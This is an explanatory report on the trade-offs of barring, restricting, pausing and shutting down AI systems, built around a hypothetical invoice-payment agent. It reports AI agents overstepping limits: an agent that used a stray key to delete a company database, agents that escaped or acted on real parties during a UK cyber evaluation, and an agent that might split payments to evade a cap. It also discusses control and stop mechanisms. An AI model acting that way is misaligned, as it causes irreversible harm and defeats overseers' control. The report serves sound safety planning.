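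The study provides little evidence of what programmers would lose without any AI, because the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard all kept working in Italy throughout the ban. People could also still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, and Italian searches for such services jumped. With such close substitutes available, the loss should be small. *Beyond Code* describes a field experiment in which developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, which suggests that a ban on every such tool would have hurt more.

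The findings also call for caution because Kreitmeir and Raschky could see only public projects and judged experience by the age of a user's account. In addition, ChatGPT in 2023 mostly answered questions, whereas an agent in 2026 does much of the work itself. Still, the study shows that an operator shouldn't assume a popular tool is valuable. It also shows how a ban can disrupt the work of people who had no say in it. The authority was protecting people whose data OpenAI had collected, but any disruption fell on programmers and their employers.

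### When the service goes down

Outages provide more recent evidence, and they happen often enough to study in large numbers. *AIDA* (2026) presents a registry of 709 disruptions at 17 AI vendors and compares them with activity on the Ethereum blockchain over 15,600 hours (about 21 months). It covers trading bots, which profit from price differences between markets, and the small programs on the blockchain that carry out the bots' trades.

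During OpenAI outages, traders created new bots at 0.68 times the usual rate (confidence interval 0.48 to 0.94). Across all vendors' outages, bots that were already running continued at 0.99 times their usual rate. The drop in new bots remained after accounting for simultaneous failures at cloud providers, which might have slowed the traders' work directly.

This is probably because people use AI to write the bots, but the bots trade without it. The invoice agent, by contrast, calls its model for every invoice, so an outage would stop payments.

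Traders could have switched to another vendor during an outage, but for a few hours that was presumably not worth the trouble. Some of the missing work also seems to have been only delayed. The creation of new programs recovered on the third day of a disruption, and just after an outage it rose to about twice the normal rate, although that estimate is very uncertain. Waiting may therefore be the best fallback for a short outage. If the invoice firm's agent is down for a morning and catches up in the afternoon, the firm loses almost nothing. Even a full day's delay would cost it less than the $11,750 it would spend on bringing in the clerks, though its suppliers would have to wait.

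This evidence comes from one unusual trade whose members are mostly anonymous. The interval is also wide, running from a 6% drop to a 52% drop. The effect could be very different in a hospital or a call centre.

### Skills that fade

The fallback may get worse while a system is in use, especially if the fallback is a person who no longer gets much practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

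Four Polish centres introduced AI software for detecting polyps during colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The Hospitalist reports that they then chose at random which examinations to do with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared the examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

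If lost skill explains the whole difference, about six more patients in every 100 examined without AI went home with an undetected adenoma, a harm that would not appear in the hospital's accounts.

Lost skill may not explain the fall. Patients were randomly assigned only after the software arrived, so the earlier and later patients may not be comparable. The mix of patients, the season or some other trend could have changed the rate. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can lose skill, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance.

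A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

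| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Their results after the AI phase, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before it, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the software.

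The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before, but the confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12 is consistent with a moderate decline. The comparable Polish figure was 0.69, and its interval of 0.53 to 0.89 overlaps the Norwegian one. The Norwegian researchers also counted only larger polyps, which are presumably harder to miss, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. On this evidence, an operator should treat lost skill as a real possibility of unknown size and measure it among its own staff. The invoice firm could give its clerks a few hundred old invoices every quarter and count the mistakes.

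Using a system also causes people to lose skills, though the loss shows only when the system stops. A firm should consider this loss when deciding whether to adopt the system, as well as when stopping it. If it considers the loss only when stopping, each later stop will be more expensive than the last, and the firm may keep a poor system because nobody can do the work any more.

### Waiting for safer cars

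People can die when a system that might have saved them is kept out of use. *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, estimates this effect for self-driving cars. It compares allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The comparison covers 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve.

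Over 15 years, the permissive policy of introducing autonomous vehicles sooner saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting led to about the same number of deaths at best, and in some cases to more than half a million additional deaths. Introducing the cars sooner saves more lives partly because the savings begin earlier and partly because cars improve faster when more of them are on the road.

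The main reply is that early failures could turn the public against self-driving cars and delay the better ones that would have followed. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes the safety official Mark Rosekind, who said in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that self-driving cars took over all driving at once, which is unrealistic. Cars 10% safer than people would save 3,520 lives a year, and cars 90% safer would save 31,680. A backlash that kept the better cars off the road for one year would cancel nine years of the early benefit.

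So a person can favour waiting without believing that the early cars are more dangerous than human drivers. They need only believe that selling them nine years early, for example, would delay the nearly perfect cars by more than a year. If early use also speeds up improvement, as Kalra and Groves assumed, the delay would have to be longer to justify waiting. The likelihood and length of such a backlash depend on politics and can't be determined from a model of road safety.

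The permissive policy is also hard to apply, because someone has to show that a car is 10% safer. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, that would take more than 11 billion test miles. A regulator would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as minor crashes or simulations, and might approve some cars that were worse than human drivers. In the report's scenarios, the car's safety is already known. Records from fleets now on the road are a better basis for a decision today than a margin that two researchers assumed in 2017.

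Each mistake harms different people. If a regulator allows an unsafe self-driving car, its victims can be identified and their families can sue the manufacturer. If the regulator waits too long to allow a safer one, people die in ordinary crashes and nobody connects their deaths with the decision. That gives both regulators and manufacturers a reason to be more cautious than a simple count of deaths would justify.

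### Holding back while competitors do not

If one AI developer withholds its newest model while others keep selling theirs, its customers can often switch to a rival's model and lose little. The developer loses their business, and the public gains less safety than if all developers had withheld their models.

Anthropic used this problem to explain why it abandoned a pledge. Its safety policy, introduced in September 2023, had linked a model's capabilities to required safeguards. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, the company was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment when it took effect on February 24.

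Anthropic argues in its new policy that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

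The argument that a careful developer's pause could make the world less safe holds only if the pause adds more risk from other developers than it removes. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a total risk of about 3%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to about 2%. The pause raises the total only if it increases the risk from each of the other two to more than 1.5%. This could happen if customers and researchers moved to them, or if the careful company had been pushing them to adopt better safeguards. Anthropic says in its policy that something like this could happen, but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

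Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the change. It wrote that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for more capable models. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

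Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he thinks meeting the old policy's later requirements would have meant pausing, potentially for years. He expects that most people would have seen a pause as a false alarm while the evidence of danger remained unclear. He does not rule out that a pause by one company might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want to commit to one in advance. He also says he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is in tension with a policy whose stated reason is a collective action problem.

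The old pledge may also have discouraged honest assessment. Williams and Freund point out that a company that must pause when a model reaches a threshold has an incentive not to declare that the model has reached it. A manager at the invoice firm could likewise be reluctant to report a fault if she then had to pay for the clerks out of her own budget.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-level research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies when several companies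 are close together and one is careless, the situation that most worries Anthropic's critics. These terms are from version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic had revised four more times by July 8, 2026.

Some critics doubt that the old promise was ever worth much. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed to anything. Williams and Freund note that earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that readers easily got the impression that the promise was binding, and says Anthropic is responsible for that. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as giving up on hard commitments, but would rather Anthropic do this openly than quietly just before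 a release.

Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. On balance they came to support the new policy, partly because it requires Anthropic to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. Those reports will still rely mostly on Anthropic's assessment of itself.

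Anthropic has described what would be lost in a pause, but it is also the party with the most to lose from one. It would lose revenue and investors, and it has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The public-spirited and commercial arguments support the same decision, so outsiders can't tell from the decision which carried more weight. That doesn't make the public-spirited argument wrong, and Williams and Freund, who don't work for the company, also think the collective action problem is real.

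The losses from a pause depend heavily on its length. OpenAI could wait nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. A pause of several years would leave a developer with an ageing model against much better competitors, and no leading developer has tried a pause that long. Voluntary pledges are therefore most believable for delays of weeks or months, while customers are still willing to use the company's previous model.

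## Restricting a system instead of barring it

Barring the invoice agent would cost the firm $70,000 a month, while letting it make every payment would risk a loss of $1 million in a single day. If a small part of the agent's work carries most of the risk, the firm can avoid this choice by keeping the agent from doing that part while letting it do the rest.

### Five kinds of limit

The simplest restriction is to limit who may use a system. This guards against misuse by strangers but denies the system's benefits to everyone left out. It fails when an approved user is dishonest, when somebody steals an approved user's account, or when the provider can't tell who its users are, as happened when the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. It also doesn't prevent the system's own errors, such as misreading bank details, which can occur however trustworthy the user is.

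A provider can also open a system to everyone but turn off particular functions. In principle, users lose only the dangerous function, but dangerous and legitimate uses are hard to separate. Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of its restricted Mythos models, passes some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to divert some legitimate security work too. In other fields, the safeguards may have little effect on performance. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and on one benchmark of scientific tasks Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

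Function limits fail when users persuade a model to do what it should refuse. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model still complies with some of these requests, OpenAI also runs separate programs that screen for misuse. Removing a function is safer than training a model to refuse to use it, because nobody can persuade the invoice agent to make a foreign payment if it has no tool for making one.

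Limits on operating conditions keep a system to situations somebody has tested it in. The invoice firm might let its agent handle only English invoices, and only during banking hours, when a person can still hold a payment. The firm then loses the agent's help with all other invoices. This kind of limit fails when a change goes unnoticed. An invoice from the new Polish subsidiary may be in English but have the date in an unfamiliar order. Conditions that another system can check are more dependable. For example, OpenAI's specialised security model GPT-6 Cyber accepts programmers' requests only from approved networks by default, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

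An operator can also limit how much a system does without approval. This is most useful for actions that are hard to reverse, but it takes staff time and causes delays. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes settings that can require a person's approval before consequential actions, and suggests that businesses start with a narrow configuration and widen it. The main weakness is that the person approving may stop checking carefully. A clerk who had to check all 500 of the agent's daily payments would see a wrong one about every four working days, and few people would still be reading carefully by then.

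The last limit is on a system's tools and credentials. Under the rule that security engineers call "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task needs. This reduces the damage from errors, from attackers who take over the agent and from an agent that exceeds its instructions. In TechTarget's *For CISOs, dawn of OpenAI Daybreak brings good and bad news*, the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth recommends combining least privilege with sandboxing, which confines a system to a closed environment. Gulf News reports that Britain's NCSC also advises watching for an agent's attempts to gain wider access.

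Least privilege makes an agent less flexible, since it can't do a useful job that nobody foresaw. Staff who tire of requesting permissions one at a time may grant broad access and never withdraw it. A tool may also allow an agent to do more than it seems to. An agent that has email but no access to the bank account could still email the bank and ask for a transfer.

All five limits are much stronger when something other than the model enforces them. A bank, for example, can reject any payment above a limit whether or not the agent follows its rules. International Business Times Australia reports that GPT-6 Cyber, tested without instructions to behave safely, overstepped its limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Even at the lower rate, the invoice agent would break a rule about seven times a month.

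### A $5,000 limit on the invoice agent

Suppose the agent may prepare every payment but release only those under $5,000 to accounts the firm already knows. Clerks check and release the others. The effect depends on the mix of payments, so the calculation needs some assumptions:

- The agent can release 85% of payments, or 425 a day. The other 75 go to clerks.
- Checking a prepared payment costs $3, compared with $7 for handling an invoice from the start.
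- A wrong payment within the limit loses $800 on average, and one outside it loses $8,800. Together these give the earlier average of $2,000.
- Clerks miss all of the agent's occasional errors, but they notice when every payment in front of them is wrong.

In an ordinary month, clerks check 1,500 payments at a cost of $4,500. Nothing else changes, so the firm keeps $65,500 of its $70,000 saving. In a mass failure lasting a day, the agent releases 425 wrong payments and the firm loses $340,000 instead of $1 million.

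| Who releases payments | Monthly saving compared with clerks alone | Loss from a day of mass failure | Working days of saving that the loss cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent releases all | $70,000 | $1,000,000 | 286 |
| The agent releases those within the limit | $65,500 | $340,000 | 104 |
| Clerks release all | $40,000 | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The limit costs the firm 6% of the saving and removes 66% of the loss, because the few payments outside it account for about two-thirds of the money at risk. A firm whose invoices were nearly all for $4,900 would gain almost nothing from the same limit.

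The limit also shortens the test. Without it, the firm needed about 860 working days with no mass failure to show that the agent was worth using, but with it the firm needs about 310. If the clerks spot a mass failure a quarter of the way through the day, the loss falls to $85,000 and the test to about 78 working days, or four months. The firm might finish that test before the vendor replaces the model.

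But the rule limits the size of each payment, not the number, so an agent stuck in a loop could release 4,250 small payments and lose $3.4 million. The firm therefore also needs a daily cap. If the agent's payments normally total $500,000 a day and the bank rejects anything beyond $600,000, a fault in the agent can lose the firm at most $600,000 in a day. An agent might also get a blocked $12,000 payment through by splitting it into three, unless the payment software adds up what each supplier receives.

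Another weakness is that limiting payments to known accounts gives little protection against fraud if the agent can edit the supplier file. The agent in the earlier test often accepted forged requests to change a supplier's bank details, so one forged email could turn a thief's account into a known account. The agent should be able to read the supplier file but not change it.

### Face recognition in Detroit

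Human approval can fail even when people check a system's output. Detroit's police used face recognition software, which compares a picture of a suspect with a database of faces. A 2019 policy limited its use to violent crimes and home invasions, and required officers to treat a match only as a lead and confirm it. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, after the software matched her to video footage and the victim then picked her photograph from a line-up. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

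The limit on purpose did not help, because it allowed the software to be used for violent crimes such as carjacking. The human check failed because it was not independent of the software. A program that searches a large database for similar faces will often find an innocent person who resembles the culprit, and a witness may then pick that person because of the same resemblance.

The city tightened its rules in June 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020 after another false match. Officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they hold the line-up. The police also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which they used the software to obtain arrest warrants.

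A few known wrongful arrests aren't enough to calculate an error rate, and nobody outside the police can count the cases the software helped to solve. But the arrests showed how the check had failed, which was enough to repair it without banning the software. The invoice firm's clerks could make the same mistake if they checked a payment only against the agent's summary. They should compare the payment with the original invoice and the supplier's contract.

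### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of one group of abilities, those related to computer security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had similar models, and it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous output. It said it had no plans for a general release.

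Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, the restriction also kept everyone else from using it in fields where it raised no concern.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

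Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it did not have the safeguards needed for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. One week later it announced Fable 5 for the general public. This was probably possible because Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative. Security teams that needed more than Fable 5 allowed had no formal programme for requesting access to Mythos. Anthropic was still preparing one and gave no date.

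Access to those abilities has since come to depend more on applying than on being invited. From October 6, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is open to applicants on any paid plan. Mythos 5.2, a later version, is still available only to vetted organisations, which now include life scientists as well as defenders.

### GPT-6 Astra

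OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. It released the model widely but held back the most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, got access first, on September 3, and that paying customers and software developers were to follow within days. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, code that demonstrates how to attack a flaw.

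Only a small group of testers could use the system's full abilities at first. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

This preserved far more value than withholding the whole model, because someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet could get it in September. But OpenAI warned that its checks might also interrupt legitimate work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that reaches the model through OpenAI's programming interface stops. If the invoice firm had built its agent through the interface, OpenAI's limits could leave a batch of payments half finished,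 whatever limits the firm had set itself.

On November 5 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research. OpenAI gave it first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for testing attacks with the target's permission, and planned to include all approved Red customers within weeks. By then both companies had similar arrangements, with a public model that had some functions blocked and a less restricted one for vetted users.

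### Who gets access

The main complaint about this arrangement is that two companies now choose who can defend themselves with the best tools. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that access to models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it, even if its staff are better.

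The limits may also hurt the people they are meant to help. Many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers object that even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage to attackers, who can use freely available models with the safeguards removed.

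Others suspect that the restriction is a sales technique. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI also promoted safety worries while withholding access. Marketing is less persuasive as a complete explanation because software maintainers have confirmed and repaired some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. But a restricted product can be both dangerous and well marketed, and Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

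Both companies have tried to reduce the inequality with subsidies. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and volunteer software maintainers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Subsidies help those who can't afford access, but not those the company turns down. Published criteria and an outside body to hear appeals would help rejected applicants. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run work like Project Glasswing, but it hasn't said that this organisation would decide who gets access.

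Whether the inequality is worth accepting depends on what the favoured defenders do with their head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Finding flaws is now faster than verifying and repairing them, which people still have to do. OpenAI's page on Daybreak reports 1,885 possible flaws in open-source projects, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers had accepted. Some of the findings may turn out to be harmless, so the gap between findings and patches is not an exact measure of unrepaired flaws. But if most of the repairs come after other companies have comparable models, the restriction will have achieved much less than one would expect from the number of discoveries.

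### When the weights are public

Anthropic and OpenAI can enforce these limits because customers' requests go to computers that they or their cloud partners control, where they can check the account, screen the request and cut off a user who breaks the rules. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the screening software and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names both weaknesses in its headline. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer usually can't see what people do on their own machines. Anyone who stole the weights of a restricted model could use it just as freely.

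Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. Anthropic could expand access from 50 organisations to 200 and stop there if something went wrong. A developer that publishes the weights and discovers a dangerous ability afterwards can release a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one, and stopping copies that other people run is a much harder problem.

The operator's own limits, by contrast, remain in place. The $5,000 rule works as well with a downloaded model as with a rented one, as long as the bank and the payment software enforce it. A firm that runs its own copy even gains some control. When Anthropic suspended its two newest models under the government order in June, customers who relied on them had to find something else, while a firm with a downloaded model could have kept paying invoices.

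That independence is one of the best arguments for open release. Published weights also let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission, and let a hospital or a bank use it without sending confidential data to another company. Small organisations that no vetting programme would cover can use them too. Open release also leaves less power with a few developers, which addresses the complaint about unequal access more completely than any subsidy could.

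Supporters of open release can add that attackers already have capable open models, so withholding another one mainly hurts defenders. This argument is convincing when the new model is no more dangerous than those already available, but much weaker for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said was months ahead of what most rivals could offer. Defenders need time to install patches, because a single unpatched flaw is enough for an attacker. For such a model, a period of restricted access seems the better choice, since the developer can still publish the weights later. The case for waiting weakens as other developers catch up, and continued restriction protects very little once someone publishes an equally capable model.

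## Building the means to stop a system

Even with a daily cap, the invoice agent can lose up to $600,000 each day until someone stops it. The firm should build the means to stop the agent before connecting it to the bank, because in an emergency staff will have no time to work out which keys the agent holds or who answers the bank's phone at night.

### Levels of intervention

An operator can interrupt an AI system at several levels. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describe levels ranging from computer hardware and buildings to software and network connections. At each level, at least one party can intervene, either narrowly or broadly. For example, the owner of a network can block one address or disconnect many, and the owner of a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

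For the invoice agent, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | What carries on | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | End one task | End all the agent's processes | Payments already sent, and any program that restarts the agent | The firm's IT staff |
| Credentials | Revoke the payment key | Revoke every key the agent holds | Reading and drafting, and sessions that were already open | The firm's IT staff and the services that issued the keys |
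| Network | Block the connection to the bank | Cut the agent's server off from everything | Processes on the server | The firm's IT staff |
| Model service | Close the firm's account | Withdraw the model from all customers | The agent software, which may switch to another model | The developer or a cloud provider |
| Chips | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole group | The same model on other chips | The data centre's owner |
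| Data centre | Close one hall | Close the site | The same model at other sites | The data centre's owner |
| Bank | Hold one payment | Freeze the firm's account | The agent itself | The bank |

The firm will mostly need the top three levels and the bank. Disconnecting a chip would achieve little, because a large model service spreads requests over many machines and would pass the firm's invoices to another. Closing a data centre would stop the agent only if the service had no other site.

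Broad actions suit other kinds of incident. Feldgoise and colleagues compare a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an agent that has escaped a closed environment without its operator noticing. The developer can deal with the criminal by blocking an address or account, but responding to the escaped agent may require owners who have never worked together to take several broad actions at once.

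An organisation that doesn't know how far an incident has spread tends to shut down more than it needs to. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that this can lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". Saul (2026), who runs incident response for customers of the cloud company Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a list of every key, service account and delegated permission an AI system uses. Saul also recommends a decision tree that covers which parts the organisation can isolate without breaking its other work, and the consequences of doing nothing.

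The list might show the invoice firm that its agent and its payroll software use the same bank key, so revoking the key would also stop everyone's wages. Britain's NCSC advises giving every agent its own identity. Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that staff can then tell which agent did something odd and switch off only that one.

### What a stop leaves behind

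Suppose the agent sends the bank 40 payments at 4:00, scheduled for 5:00. At 4:10 a clerk notices that the account numbers are wrong, and an engineer ends the agent's process. The bank still has 40 valid instructions and will carry them out at 5:00. Revoking the agent's key at 4:15 won't help if the bank checked it only when the batch arrived. The bank has to put the batch on hold before 5:00. After that, the firm has to recover the money from the recipients.

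Ending the process can also cause errors. If the engineer ends it after the bank accepts a payment but before the agent records the payment, the agent may pay again when it restarts. The usual remedy is a unique reference for each payment, so that the bank can reject a repeat. Other software may also hold unfinished work. A message queue might resend a failed request, and a scheduler set up to improve reliability might restart the agent every hour.

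The NCSC published interim advice on August 20, 2026, which it plans to replace with formal guidance. The agency tells organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it says this may take more than stopping the AI process, and recommends controls that can quickly restrict network access and cut communication between agents and the model behind them.

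These controls prevent new actions but don't reverse earlier ones, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own research. On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But agents had already acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of its 122 runs of the exercise, and AISI catalogued 19 of these actions.

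Some damage also happens too quickly for a person to interrupt. In *Containing AI agents of chaos*, Vallas describes an agent at the company PocketOS that found an overly powerful key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the customer database and its backups in nine seconds. Vallas works for a security vendor with an interest in physical disconnection, but the speed of the deletion is a fair argument against relying on a stop button. An access rule that kept the agent from reaching the backups would have helped more than any stop mechanism.

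An organisation harmed by someone else's agent has even fewer options. It can block traffic at its own network boundary but can't shut down the agent on somebody else's server. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that American guidance leaves such organisations exposed. The NCSC's advice helps a little by encouraging operators to make their agents' traffic easy to attribute, for instance with internet addresses that anyone can look up, so that a victim knows whom to contact.

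### Three ways to stop a machine

Designers of industrial machinery also have to choose between stopping at once and finishing an action safely. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for machines' electrical equipment and the first part of IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), divides stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them:

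- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, and then cuts it.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, according to the manual for JVL's *Mac050*, an electric motor. It must also override all other functions in every operating mode. Category 2 is only for changing from one operating mode to another, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*.

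An AI agent's ability to act depends more on keys and connections than on electricity, so in a category 0 stop the operator revokes its keys, cuts its network access and ends its processes all at once. This suits an agent under an attacker's control, an agent that is deleting data, or a model that has escaped from a cybersecurity test. The operator accepts that some work will be left half-finished because any delay could allow more harm.

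A category 1 stop suits systems that are dangerous to interrupt halfway. A self-driving car that loses power on a motorway may cause a crash, so it should leave the traffic first. The invoice agent should finish or cancel its current payment and record the result before it loses its keys. This would prevent the double payments caused by ending the process at the wrong moment.

A category 2 stop suits routine pauses, such as a software update. The agent keeps its memory, open sessions and access, as it does in a bypass. This is the most convenient kind of stop, so many products probably offer it as their "pause" button. An operator who relies on that button in an emergency has to trust the agent not to act, because it still can.

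In a category 1 stop, something outside the agent has to enforce the deadline. The agent normally makes about one payment a minute, so giving it 60 seconds to finish would allow one or two more. An agent stuck in a loop might send hundreds in that time. The firm therefore needs an orderly stop for ordinary errors and an immediate one for an agent that is out of control, and its staff need to know when to use each.

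### How often a stop mechanism fails

A stop mechanism can break, and nobody may notice until it is needed. Engineers in the oil, gas and chemical industries have calculated how much it helps to install more than one channel. A channel includes everything from the sensor that detects a problem to the device that stops the process. For the invoice agent, one channel might be a program at the firm that watches the day's payments and revokes the agent's keys if the payments look wrong. Another might be a similar monitor at the bank that blocks payments.

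Suppose each channel develops a hidden fault at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years on average. The firm tests the channels once a year and repairs any faults it finds. The chance that a given channel has failed *t* years after a test is about 0.02*t*. This grows from zero to 2% over the year, so the channel's average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when somebody needs it, is 1%.

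If either of two channels can stop the agent, a stop fails only when both channels fail. The chance of that at time *t* is (0.02*t*)². The average of *t*² over a year is one third, so the average chance of a failed stop is 0.0004 ÷ 3, or about 0.013%. The second channel makes a failed stop 75 times less likely.

If both channels must agree to stop the agent, a fault in either prevents the stop. The chance of failure is then about 0.04*t*, which averages 2%, twice the figure for a single channel. With three channels, any two of which can stop the agent, a stop fails if two of them have faults. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of failure is about 3 × (0.02*t*)², which averages 0.04%.

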